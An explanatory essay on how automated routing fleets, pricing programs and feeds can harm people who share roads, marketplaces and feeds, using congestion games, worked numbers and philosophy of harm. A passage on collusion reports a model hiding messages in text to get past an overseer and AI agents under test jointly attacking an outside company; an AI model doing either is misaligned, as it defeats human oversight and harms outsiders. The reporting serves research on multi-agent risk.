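# When cooperating or successful automated agents harm the people who share their infrastructure

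## Shared infrastructure, automated agents and congestion games

Software now chooses routes, sets prices, places orders and ranks posts in systems that people also use. Sometimes it works well and leaves those people worse off. Traffic is the simplest example. A town has two river crossings, a short one with little capacity and a longer one with more, and the same thousand people drive across every morning. Some of them then subscribe to a service that chooses their crossing, or switch from their own cars to robotaxis run by a single company. The roads stay the same, and the other drivers leave at their usual hour and take their usual route, but their travel time changes.

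When software steers some of the cars in a town, the other drivers' trips may take longer or shorter. In *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025) modelled such a town and found both outcomes, depending on how many vehicles the software steers and toward what goal. On a realistic map the effect can be small. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated the German city of Ingolstadt with 40% self-driving cars, each learning the route that was fastest for itself. The other drivers' trips took 1.7% longer, which is about half a minute on a half-hour trip.

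### What roads, marketplaces and feeds share

Shared infrastructure is a system with limited capacity or common rules that people and automated agents use together, such as a road network, an online marketplace or a content feed. An automated agent here means any software that makes choices in such a system for a person, a firm or a platform, including both navigation apps with fixed rules and cars that learn.

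Each of these systems has a scarce resource. On a road it is space, in a marketplace it is stock at a given price, and in a feed it is attention, since a reader looks at a few dozen posts and whatever takes the top place pushes something else down. One user's choice therefore changes what is left for the others, and the chooser usually has no reason to care. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit to others that the chooser does not take into account.

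The differences between roads, marketplaces and feeds matter just as much when someone claims harm. On a road, the harm is delay, which is measured in minutes, and most drivers both cause and suffer it. In a marketplace, what a buyer overpays goes to a seller, so one person's loss need not be a loss overall. Sellers are also supposed to harm one another by undercutting prices, so cooperation between them raises suspicion of collusion. On a feed, one firm typically writes the rules and runs the software that ranks the posts. The reader has no second feed to compare it with, and no unit of harm as convenient as the minute.

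*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as agents seeking ways to jointly improve their welfare. This definition assumes it is already settled which agents' welfare counts. It includes no protection for outsiders, the people who are affected by a group's choices but whose interests the group does not count.

### Route choice as a game

The graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) treats route choice as a game with a very large number of players. Each player's travel time depends on how many others pick the same roads, so players can delay one another without any ill intent. Theorists call this a congestion game.

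To predict what the players will do, the textbook assumes that every driver wants the fastest route and knows the travel times. If two routes are in use and one is faster, drivers switch to it, and it fills up until the times are equal. This state is called the user equilibrium, in which no driver could arrive sooner if only that driver changed route. All routes in use between the same two points then take equally long, and no unused route is faster.

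The system optimum is the assignment of drivers to routes that gives the lowest total travel time. The two states generally differ because of the externality, even though everybody is trying to save time in both. Boyles and colleagues give the example of a driver who takes the congested freeway to save a minute or two and adds a few seconds to the trip of everyone behind. They compare this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. In their version, a suspect who testifies takes one year off her own sentence and adds fourteen to her partner's. Both testify and serve fourteen years each, but they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

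The size of the externality depends on how travel time responds to traffic. Write t(q) for the time a route takes when q cars use it, and t′(q) for the amount by which one more car raises that time. Each of the q cars bears the increase, so the newcomer adds q·t′(q) minutes to the others' total travel time, which is called the marginal cost of a vehicle. The driver considers only t(q), but the trip adds t(q) + q·t′(q) to the town's total travel time. Boyles and colleagues show that at the system optimum this sum is equal on all routes in use. Selfish drivers would therefore produce the optimum by themselves if each also bore the delay they cause to others.

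### Two routes and a thousand drivers

The network of Jamróz and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. A thousand drivers must get from one point to another by route A or route B. With q cars on a route, the trip takes:

- on A, 5 × (1 + (q/500)²) minutes
- on B, 15 × (1 + (q/800)²) minutes

Road A takes 5 minutes when empty and road B takes 15. Their capacities are 500 and 800 cars, and at capacity each road takes twice as long as when empty. A thousand cars use about 77% of the combined capacity, which is moderate traffic. If they all took A, each would need 25 minutes, so some have to take B.

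How many do so depends on how people choose. Real drivers do not find the faster route every time. Transport modellers often describe them with the logit rule, under which the faster route attracts more drivers but never all of them:

share on A = e^(−T_A/β) / (e^(−T_A/β) + e^(−T_B/β))

T_A and T_B are the two travel times and β is the spread, which measures how far drivers' choices stray from the clock. With a small β nearly everyone takes the faster route; with a very large one the choice amounts to a coin toss. Jamróz and colleagues set the spread at 5 minutes. Since the times depend on the shares and the shares on the times, one has to look for the split that reproduces itself, and it lies at about 670 cars on A. (Their own simulation is richer. Its drivers have fixed individual tastes, update their expectations after each trip and now and then pick a route at random.)

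With q cars on A and 1,000 − q on B, the user equilibrium is the point where the two travel times are equal, at about 755 cars on A. The system optimum is the point where t + q·t′ is equal on both routes, at about 597 cars on A. The table shows all three states (own calculation).

| State | Cars on A | Cars on B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect human choice (logit, spread 5) | 670 | 330 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 15.16 |
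| User equilibrium | 755 | 245 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.41 |
| System optimum | 597 | 403 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 14.82 |

The state in which every driver chooses perfectly is the slowest of the three. At the user equilibrium, a trip takes 16.4 minutes on either A or B, but a driver on A delays the others by a total of 22.8 minutes and a driver on B by only 2.8 (own calculation). Moving one car from A to B would save the town about 20 minutes a day with practically no loss of time for its driver, yet no driver has a reason to move. When drivers choose imperfectly, more of them end up on B by accident, and everyone on A has a faster trip.

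The price of anarchy is total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by total travel time at the optimum. In the two-route town it is about 1.11 (own calculation). When travel times grow with the square of traffic, as they do here, the upper bound that Boyles and colleagues give works out to about 1.63 for any network, so the town is a mild case by the theory's standards. Compared with the optimum, the equilibrium still adds about 26 hours of driving every morning, summed over the thousand drivers.

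Imperfect choices help here only because random errors push the split toward half and half, and with these numbers the optimum lies in that direction. With 1,000 drivers, even tossing a coin gives a lower mean travel time than perfect choice, at 15.43 minutes. With 250 drivers, everyone should take A and arrive in 6.25 minutes, which is both the equilibrium and the optimum, while tossing coins gives a mean of 10.34 minutes (own calculation). The size of the gaps also depends on the travel-time formula. In a comparable example from Boyles and colleagues, a road at capacity is only 15% slower than an empty one, whereas here it takes twice as long.

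The averages also don't show which drivers lose time. Suppose the town moves from imperfect human choice to the system optimum, with as few people as possible changing route. Mean travel time falls by a third of a minute. About 597 drivers stay on A and save 1.9 minutes each, the 330 already on B lose 1.3, and the 73 who have to move from A to B lose 4.8 (own calculation). Two drivers in five are therefore worse off, even though total travel time falls. If the town instead moves from imperfect choice to the user equilibrium, the 670 drivers on A lose 2.4 minutes each and the other 330 gain 1.1.

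The spread in the logit rule covers both mistakes and preferences. A driver may take B because she misjudges the times, or because she likes the road by the river. Software that moves her to the faster route helps her in the first case but perhaps not in the second, and we cannot tell from traffic counts which case applies.

### Agents that learn

In the two-route model, the operator of a fleet (a group of vehicles whose routes are chosen together toward one goal) knows the travel-time formulas and predicts perfectly how many people will take each route. No operator in a real city has this knowledge, so researchers often let the vehicles learn through multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. "Multi-agent" means that several programs learn at once in the same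 environment, each changing the conditions the others face.

In the experiments of Psarou and colleagues, simulated humans commute for 300 days, each choosing among four routes, until their habits settle. Automated vehicles then replace some of them, keeping the same departure times, destinations and possible routes. The simplest reward for the vehicles is negative travel time, so a shorter trip brings a higher reward. Training lasts 10,000 simulated days, or about 27 years, during which the remaining humans do not adapt, because the simulation draws their routes from the habits they formed earlier. Real drivers would presumably react. The results therefore show how well machines can exploit a fixed pattern of human behaviour, but are weaker evidence of where a city would end up after people had adjusted.

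### Where the question comes from

Much of the traffic research on this problem, including both simulation studies above, comes from a group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and its COeXISTENCE project. The European Research Council is funding the project with about €1.5 million from March 2023 to the end of February 2028, according to TRIMIS's *Playing urban mobility games with intelligent machines*, an entry in the European Commission's transport research database. CORDIS's *Winning the urban mobility game with AI*, the Commission's general record of the project, describes the scenario of interest, in which machines take collective decisions that improve the whole transport system's performance but leave people with longer trips, higher costs or pressure to give up their travel habits. In *COeXISTENCE*, a set of slides, project leader Kucharski hypothesizes that intelligent machines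 "will learn to win at the cost of humans".

The work has four steps: simulate cities with mixed traffic, discover conflicts between people and machines, assess them, and mitigate them by training machines to reach their own goals while easing the conflicts. The project description mentions pricing, fleet management and choice of transport as well as routes, but the first periodic report, CORDIS's *Playing urban mobility games with intelligent machines*, which covers the period to August 2025, is specifically about route choice.

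A project that sets out to find harmful scenarios will tend to find some. Its simulations can show that a kind of harm is possible and under what conditions it appears, but they are poor evidence of how common it is or will be. The group also made its argument that earlier research overlooked the negative side in its own case for funding. Still, it has published results that count against its hypothesis, including settings where human drivers gain more from a self-interested fleet than the fleet's own vehicles do.

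The other starting point, the 2020 agenda by Dafoe and colleagues, is more hopeful. They wrote it to persuade AI researchers to work on cooperation as a problem in its own right, though they list exclusion and coercion as possible downsides. One of their two opening examples is self-driving cars. They ask whether drivers could all do better than in the usual equilibrium by following a joint policy, and whether a navigation app could bring this about without giving anyone a reason to opt out.

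In the two-route town, the first half of that question can be answered by having drivers take turns, with each using route B on two days out of five. Everyone then averages 14.82 minutes, against 16.41 at the user equilibrium (own calculation). The COeXISTENCE group proposes such rotations under the name Wardropian cycles, and CORDIS describes them as a way to make traffic both efficient and fair over time. Opting out is the harder half, because a driver could save 6.7 minutes on every B day by switching back to A. The scheme therefore needs vehicles that follow their assigned routes. It also compares much less well with how people actually drove before, since someone who had always taken A, at 14.0 minutes, would lose by joining.

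## What counts as harm to a human user

Whether a rotation of routes harms a driver who has always taken road A depends on which trips one compares hers with.

The standard way to make this comparison is the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015) sets out in *Harm*. An event is harmful overall for a person if she is worse off because of it than she is in the closest possible world where it does not occur. The closest possible world differs from ours only as far as the event's absence requires. Adam Wingårdh calls such accounts dominant, though his paper, announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), attacks them.

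Under this definition, an agent can harm someone without bad intent, carelessness or breaking a rule. Identifying harm requires a measure of how well off the person is, such as minutes of travel time on a road, and a claim about what would otherwise have happened. Researchers can't observe that alternative, so they have to estimate it, by experiment where they can.

### Four baselines for one fleet

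Suppose 100 of the 1,000 drivers in the two-route town hand their cars over to a fleet, and the operator sends all of these cars along A, the faster road. The other 900 drivers react to the new travel times, choosing as imperfectly as before, and now average 15.39 minutes. The table compares this average with four baselines (own calculation).

| Baseline | Mean minutes | Trips of the other 900 beside the fleet |
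|---|---|---|
| The town before the fleet came | 15.16 | 14 seconds longer |
| All drivers route perfectly (user equilibrium) | 16.41 | 61 seconds shorter |
| System optimum | 14.82 | 34 seconds longer |
| The fleet's customers take the train instead | 14.00 | 83 seconds longer |

One advantage of using travel times from before the fleet came as the baseline is that people chose homes and working hours around them, and old traffic counts can confirm them. Some philosophers define harm relative to a historical baseline, and *What it means for an event to harm* defends such an account. But conditions before the fleet can differ from what they would have been later without it. If the town had grown that year, trips would have become longer even without the fleet, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly count that increase as the fleet's effect.

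The user equilibrium is the right baseline if every driver would otherwise have bought a very good navigation app. In that case, the fleet spared the town a worse outcome. An operator has an interest in using this baseline, so it should have to show that drivers were about to start choosing perfect routes. It can't rely on the equilibrium being easy to compute, since that is not evidence of what drivers would have done.

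A transport authority responsible for the whole network can reasonably judge a fleet against the system optimum, since it could perhaps have required the operator to route for everyone's benefit. It is harder to justify calling the 34 seconds a harm, because then every failure to do the best possible thing would harm somebody. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* sets out to answer five objections, one of which is that the account blurs the line between harming people and merely failing to benefit them. The optimum's 14.82 minutes is also only an average. Drivers on A would take 12.1 minutes and those on B 18.8, so a driver who would have ended up on B is better off sharing the road with the fleet.

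If the customers would otherwise have taken the train, the fleet has put a hundred extra cars on the road. The loss to the other drivers is then six times as large as in the before-and-after comparison, although the cars, roads and travel times are the same, because the customers' alternative is different.

Three of these baselines are competing answers to the same factual question of what traffic would have been like without the fleet. The counterfactual account uses whichever answer is true. The optimum is an answer only if someone was actually going to bring it about. Otherwise it is a standard for judging policy, and anyone who calls the gap between actual traffic and the optimum a harm has to argue that someone owed the drivers the optimum.

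### Who bears the cost

The account applies to individual people rather than to their average. Compared with before the fleet, about 580 of the other drivers stay on A and lose 20 seconds each. Nearly 300 stay on B, which is now emptier, and save 11 seconds each. About 20 switch from A to B and take 3.4 minutes longer (own calculation, assuming as few people as possible change route). So about a third of the people outside the fleet are slightly better off because of it.

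Some of the fleet's own customers lose time too. If they used to choose routes like everyone else, 67 of them were already taking A and now lose the same 20 seconds, while the 33 who used to take B save 3.2 minutes each. Customers who lose time can complain or cancel, and the operator has a commercial reason to listen. Other drivers on the road never agreed to anything and have no service to cancel, and the operator may never learn that they are late.

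A resident on road A, the busier road in the town, may not drive at all. More cars mean more noise and exhaust outside her window. A study that measures only travel time will leave out this harm, and the table does not include it.

### Gains that could pay for the losses

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few changes on a busy road pass this test. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939, which requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do.

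Moving the town from imperfect choice to the system optimum passes the Kaldor–Hicks test but fails the Pareto test. Each morning, the 597 drivers who stay on A gain about 1,110 minutes in total, and the other 403 lose about 770 (own calculation). The drivers who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. If they don't, the change harms 403 people on the counterfactual account, even though it benefits the town overall.

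The fleet fails both tests. Its hundred customers gain a total of 84 minutes, while the other 900 drivers lose 207 (own calculation). It could pass the Kaldor–Hicks test if a minute were worth about two and a half times as much to a customer as to the others. That could happen if the customers were much richer, because the test measures value by what people would pay. This is a good reason to report who loses as well as the total.

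Economists also distinguish real externalities from pecuniary ones, which reach other people only through prices. A car on A causes a real externality because it takes up space and slows the cars behind it. When software helps a newcomer outbid local tenants and rents rise by €20, the externality is pecuniary. Each tenant who stays loses €20 and the landlord gains it. The total is unchanged, so economists usually do not treat pecuniary externalities in a competitive market as waste that should be corrected.

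The tenants are still worse off, so on the counterfactual account the newcomers' software has harmed them. The argument about the total also depends on competition. When sellers hold a price above cost, some buyers who would have bought at cost go without, and nobody gains what these buyers lose.

Finally, it matters whether the agent has failed. A robotaxi that stalls across a junction delays the cars behind it, and so does one that correctly takes the quickest road. The maker can find and repair the fault in the stalled car, but the other car has none because it got its passenger there sooner, as intended. Checking that car against its specification will reveal a problem only if the specification includes other road users.

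### Four hard cases

Two drivers are looking for a parking space, and the one whose software predicts vacancies gets the last one. The other driver would have parked there without her, so she harmed him if harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Harm in this sense doesn't have to break a rule or violate a right, though calling this case harm sounds wrong to most people because he had no claim to the space. Here one driver gains what the other loses. But if subscribers to the software take nearly every space in the district, everyone else circles for longer, and the extra circling benefits nobody.

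A shop that loses business to a cheaper rival is also worse off than it would have been. This harm is pecuniary, and customers gain what the shop loses in margin. Almost everyone accepts such harm as part of having markets, and the shop has no right to its customers. The harm should be judged differently if the rival wins by flooding the marketplace with false orders, because customers then gain nothing from the shop's loss.

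A user may watch recommended videos until two in the morning, pressing play every time. Each click is evidence that she expected to enjoy the next video, but it doesn't show whether her night would have gone better without the recommendations, just as a smoker's purchases don't show whether cigarettes have harmed him. Her consent bears on whether the platform wronged her. Deciding whether it harmed her requires a measure of how well her life goes, which the counterfactual account does not supply. Her choices, her mood and what she says the next morning may each support a different answer. A critic who dismisses all three risks judging her good by his own taste.

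The last case is a small seller who dislikes a marketplace's ranking software but finds nearly all her buyers there. Her staying shows that she is better off on the marketplace than she would be if she left alone. The software may still harm her, because she might do better on the same marketplace without it. Perhaps all the buyers and sellers would be happier on another site, but she cannot move them. Even if she could leave easily, the harm would still be harm, though the fact that she could have avoided it matters when we assign blame.

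### Many small contributions

The fleet delays the other 900 drivers by a total of 207 minutes every morning, or about two minutes per fleet car. One car delays each driver by about a seventh of a second on average (own calculation), so each customer can say that her car makes no noticeable difference to anyone. Together, however, the hundred cars delay each of the other drivers by an average of about an hour a year, over 250 working days.

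In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered this situation typically modern. He wrote that people in small communities could affect only a few others, whereas each of us can now have real though small effects on thousands or millions. His chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" is about errors that lead people to overlook such effects. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) discusses these errors under four headings: crediting each person with a share of the total, considering acts only one at a time, ignoring small chances, and ignoring small or imperceptible effects.

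Equal shares, which would hold each fleet customer responsible for a hundredth of the delay, are a misleading measure of the harm each one does. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) repeats an objection of Parfit's, in which five people together save 25 lives although four of them would have been enough. Equal shares credit each with five lives, which would justify the fifth in joining the others even when she could have saved someone else who otherwise dies. On the road, a driver on A at the user equilibrium delays the others about eight times as much as a driver on B does (own calculation), yet equal shares would assign each of them a thousandth of the congestion.

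Parfit's advice to consider what a set of acts does, even if no single act in it does harm, was more controversial, and he soon gave it up. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) writes that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. Other philosophers kept debating the advice. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson denied that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, make any mistake when they consider single acts. Eggleston thought that the view in Parfit's book committed him to giving moral weight to mere participation. The warning about imperceptible effects has held up better, though Shrader-Frechette (1987), who accepted it, found Parfit's three main arguments for it highly questionable.

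Kagan tries to show that single acts matter. In many cases, he argues, most acts change nothing and a few trigger a large change. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. If a customer knows nothing about the day's sales, there is a 1 in 25 chance that the total number of buyers, including her, is a multiple of 25. If it is, 25 fewer chickens would have suffered had she bought none. Her expected effect is therefore 25 × 1/25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time. Her place in the queue doesn't matter, because the size of the order depends only on the total number of buyers.

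Traffic lights produce the same pattern. One more car usually changes little, but sometimes it takes the last place in a green phase and the driver behind has to wait for the next green. The formula for the two-route town averages over these jumps.

The calculation depends on the customer not knowing how many others will buy. Kagan concedes that a customer who knew that 66 other people would buy a chicken that day could buy the 67th without affecting the order. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes that expected consequences solve the problem. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes one of his reasons, which is that details about buffers in the supply chain may justify more confidence that a purchase is far from any threshold than the average suggests. The disagreement is partly about how much real people can know. A driver knows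 little about the cars around her, while the operator of a large fleet may know a great deal.

In the remaining cases, each act changes something by too little to feel. Kagan adapts Parfit's example of a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current imperceptibly. The victim says he is not in pain when no switch is on, and says he is in pain when all of them are. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, he would still say he was not in pain at the thousandth switch. Since his answer changes, at least one switch must make a difference to what he feels. Kagan concludes that all such cases are really triggering cases, and that expected effects settle them.

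Nefsky replied that Kagan had dismissed these gradual cases too quickly. Her *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* returns to one point from that reply, that a small change in a cause of harm need not make a small difference to the harm. A single drive may raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making any flood worse. She also poses a dilemma about two drivers. Ms Lavish drives her SUV along a scenic road on most Sundays for fun, while Ms Green, who otherwise lives very frugally, occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Nefsky supposes that a single trip by either woman produces the same emissions and gives the same pleasure. If the expected harm of a single drive is small enough to ignore, Ms Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday, but if it is large enough to condemn her drive, it also condemns Ms Green's.

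The first half of this dilemma is weaker for congestion than for the climate. Lost time does not have to hurt to count as a loss, and Kagan himself allows that parts of well-being other than feelings may come in imperceptible amounts. A driver on A also adds 22.8 minutes to other people's trips, far more than she saves by taking it. But the second half applies fully. Each of the 755 drivers on A could move to B and save the others about 20 minutes while losing almost nothing herself, so each seems to act wrongly by staying. Yet the town needs only 158 of them to move, and B would jam if they all did.

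Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, finds it insufficient to say that a driver on A is at fault because she takes part in something harmful, whatever her own car adds. She uses Parfit's case of ten thousand thirsty men and ten thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for them. One pint gives each man about a drop. Someone who doubts that her pint helps will not be persuaded by hearing that she would be doing her part, because she doubts that it is a part of the relief. If taking part only means expressing solidarity, she could hold up a banner and keep the water. Nefsky proposes instead that an act can help to bring about a result even if it does not make the difference by itself.

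Much of this difficulty goes away when one operator routes many automated vehicles. The rule that sends a hundred cars down A is a single decision with an effect of 207 minutes a day, so the operator cannot use the seventh of a second as an excuse. The difficulty returns when a hundred households each buy a routing program from a different firm, because then no single person or firm has decided on the outcome.

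### If someone else would have done the same

Suppose a second operator was ready to launch an identical service if the first did not. Without the first fleet, the other 900 drivers would still have averaged 15.39 minutes. On the counterfactual account, the first fleet has harmed nobody, even though its cars are the ones delaying them. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because the first event causes the damage and prevents another that would have caused it. The counterfactual account would excuse nearly every operator in a competitive industry, because a rival would usually have done the same.

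Some defenders of the account accept the verdict. They can say that the first fleet made no difference to the other drivers, and that if it did something wrong, the wrong was not harm. Others reply that the relevant alternative depends on context, so in a discussion about banning such fleets, the right comparison is with the town without any. Critics answer with cases in which the context already fixes what would have happened. In one such case, the operator was free to leave the town alone but would have launched a much worse service if it had not launched this one. It is hard to believe that the milder service did the drivers no harm.

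Neil Feit instead allows several events to harm someone together, if they form the smallest group of events without which the person would have been better off. This account works if both operators launch and either fleet alone would have caused the full delay. It works less well if the second fleet stays in the garage, because a launch that never happened cannot belong to the group. In *Plural harm* (2022), Carlson, Johansson and Risberg consider both Feit's account and a later variant by Magnus Jedenheim Edling fatally flawed.

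Other accounts change the comparison. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that a situation raises particular questions about a person's good, and that only some of the possible acts are directly relevant to those questions. A historical baseline also avoids the problem, because the 15.16 minutes that drivers used to take do not depend on what a rival was planning, though it brings back the difficulty with growing towns. Daniel Immerman has proposed a "worse than nothing" account, but Johansson and Risberg reply in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that it fails when an agent performs several actions at once, as a fleet operator does every morning.

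The counterfactual account of harm would face a further difficulty even if it had no rivals. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes involve chance, there may be no definite fact about what would otherwise have happened. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any event would then range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial for a person. They argue that ruling out atypical scenarios creates other problems. Traffic studies avoid the practical side of the difficulty by averaging over many drivers and days, but this means they can't identify whom the fleet delayed on a given day.

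Pre-emption matters less for the town council's decision than for the theory of harm. If the council is deciding whether to license such fleets, it compares the town with both operators to the town with neither, and this comparison again shows the 14-second difference. If it is deciding which of the two operators should get the only licence, the choice makes no difference to the other drivers.

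## When cooperation inside a group costs those outside it

In the prisoner's dilemma, both suspects are better off if they cooperate by staying silent than if both confess. If they are guilty, their victims will want them to confess, and so will the police, who keep the two apart to prevent such cooperation.

The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Cooperation raises the joint payoff of a group's members.
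2. The joint payoff does not include what happens to outsiders.
3. A group that gets better at cooperating can therefore make outsiders worse off.

Cooperation within a group can leave outsiders better or worse off, depending largely on whether the behavior it ends was hurting or benefiting them. Drivers who crowd the same road delay one another and everyone else on it, so outsiders gain if the group puts fewer cars on it. Shops that undercut one another hurt only each other and benefit their customers, who lose when the undercutting stops.

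The first premise also needs a qualification. Coordinating can leave a group's members with less than they had at the start, because outsiders react to it. If outsiders carried on as before, the group would not have to do worse, since its members could repeat what they did separately.

### Exclusion and collusion among AI agents

Dafoe and colleagues treat the first premise as true by definition and say the harm comes from second-order effects on people the group excludes. Cryptocurrencies, the dark web and reputation systems help criminals trust one another. Bidders in an auction can agree to keep the price down, and a country that becomes more united may endanger its rivals. For this reason, societies forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam or reviewers selling favourable reviews to authors.

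They still expect cooperation to do more good than harm, provided the gains in cooperative skill are large and widely distributed. They argue that the members' gains will often outweigh the damage to outsiders. Gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train. In biology and history, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

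The claim depends mostly on the condition about distribution. A driver who shares a road with a fleet but lacks its software gets none of the members' gains. The historical argument is also weaker than it looks, because it shows which structures grew and not how their neighbours fared. Dafoe and colleagues offer the claim as a hypothesis and call for research on when it holds.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which systems of several AI agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to. Collusion has no universal definition, but it generally refers to secretive cooperation that harms someone else, often by breaking a law or rule.

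AI collusion may differ from collusion between people. A simple trading program hardly has intentions, and existing law may not cover what it does. Lawyers distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't, but coordination between programs doesn't always fit either category, for example when it arises because they share an origin. The agents may also have complementary interests, and so never have had a reason to compete.

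The law expects the members of a cartel to compete, but nobody expects one company's robotaxis to compete with each other. The broad definition of collusion as unwanted cooperation could still cover the fleet, but it doesn't specify whose objections count. If one annoyed outsider were enough, every successful team would be colluding. It is clearer to reserve "collusion" for parties who ought to be competing and to call the delay that a fleet causes an externality.

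Some methods for keeping AI systems safe also depend on agents not cooperating. When one system checks another's work, for instance, cooperation between them can harm whoever relies on the check. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and others in which one model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another model to decode. GPT-4, now an old model, got the message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, without any training in the technique. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents OpenAI was testing had worked together in July in an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.

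Research on making agents cooperate usually counts only the players' payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. Without help, all six models consistently chose not to cooperate. The two remedies that worked best were contracts, under which players pay each other depending on what they do, and a mediator, to which players can hand over their decisions. One of the paper's examples is drivers letting a navigation system choose their route.

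The paper also proves that such remedies can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. In a routing game the players are the drivers, so the calculation leaves out a resident kept awake by the traffic. If the players were two firms that had learned to keep their prices high, their cartel would count as a success by the same measure.

### Two of three firms merge

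Cooperation can hurt both the cooperating parties and their customers while helping a rival. A standard example in economics is a kind of merger that Salant, Switzer and Reynolds analysed in 1983.

Three firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. If they sell a total quantity Q, the price is P = 1 − Q. Each firm chooses its quantity taking the others' as given, and its best choice is (1 − the others' total)/2. All three firms are making their best choice when each sells 1/4. The price is then 1/4 and each firm earns 1/16.

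Now two of the firms merge. If the third firm kept selling 1/4, the merged firm would cut its sales from 1/2 to 3/8. The price would rise to 3/8, and the merged firm would earn 9/64, slightly more than the 8/64 the two firms earned before merging. But the third firm responds to the higher price by selling more, so the merged firm cuts back further, until each sells 1/3. The table shows the result, along with that of a merger of all three firms (own calculation). The buyers' gain is the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay.

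| | Three separate firms | Two merge | All three merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Joint profit of the first two firms | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.167 (equal shares) |
| Profit of the third firm | 0.063 | 0.111 | 0.083 (equal shares) |
| Buyers' gain | 0.281 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| Total | 0.469 | 0.444 | 0.375 |

When two of three firms merge, their joint profit falls from 1/8 to 1/9, and the third firm gains more than they lose. If the merged firm announces its output in advance and sticks to it, it can earn at most 1/8, which is what the two firms earned together before they merged. In a market with ten such firms, at least nine would have to merge to profit from it (own calculation).

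The rival and the buyers are both outsiders, but the merger helps the rival and hurts the buyers. After merging, the two firms cut the large output that had hurt the rival and benefited the buyers.

The members' loss depends on the assumption that firms choose quantities. If firms instead set prices for similar but not identical products, a rival usually responds to a higher price by raising its own, and the merger is profitable for its members. Buyers lose in either case unless the merger lowers production costs. The example therefore gives little reason to expect cooperation between pricing programs to be unprofitable, because those programs set prices rather than quantities.

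One number cannot describe such an outcome. *Regulation of off-network pricing in a nonneutral network* (2012), which studies deals between internet providers and companies that supply content, uses two ratios from earlier work. One compares the colluding parties' total payoff before and after the deal, and the other compares the payoff of the parties left out. In the three-firm market, the merging firms earned 1.13 times as much before the merger as after it, and the third firm earned 0.56 times as much (own calculation). Neither ratio includes the buyers, who suffer the largest loss.

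### Coalitions on parallel roads

Theorists model a coalition of drivers as a group whose coordinator assigns each member a road to minimise the members' total travel time. Everyone else takes whichever road is fastest. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler studied such groups in *The effect of collusion in congestion games* (2006).

A lone driver considers only t(q), the travel time on a road with q cars. If x of those cars belong to the coalition, its coordinator considers t(q) + x·t′(q), which includes the delay an additional car causes other members but not the delay it causes outsiders. When the coalition includes every car, x equals q and the coordinator's best plan is the system optimum, which minimizes total travel time.

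Partial coalitions do not always bring part of this improvement. *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* reports that the conjecture that they do is false for several types of games. It does hold for parallel roads between the same two points, where Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler proved that coalitions never raise total travel time.

Wan (2012) showed in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* that, on parallel roads where travel time rises ever more steeply with traffic, a coalition either leaves the user equilibrium unchanged or shortens both its own average trip and every outsider's trip. Outsiders gain most because they always take the fastest road, while the coalition's coordinator keeps some members on a slower one. For the same reason, members of a large coalition average longer trips than members of a small one.

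A coalition below a certain size has no effect, because other drivers fill any space it frees on the better road. In Wan's example of two roads with costs of x + 10 and 10x + 1, where x is the share of all drivers on the road, the threshold is a tenth of the drivers. In the two-route town, it is about 338 of the 1,000 drivers (own calculation).

A fleet of 500 cars is past the threshold. Its operator sends 291 cars along B, more than the 245 that use it at the user equilibrium, and all the other drivers take A. The first two columns of the table show the effect on travel times in minutes (own calculation). The last column differs only in that 100 of the drivers outside the fleet live where they can reach only road B.

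| | User equilibrium | Fleet of 500 | Fleet of 500, with 100 others who can only use B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on A and on B | 755 and 245 | 709 and 291 | 669 and 331 |
| Fleet members, average | 16.4 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| Other drivers with a choice | 16.4 | 15.0 | 14.0 |
| Drivers who can only use B | 16.4 | – | 17.6 |
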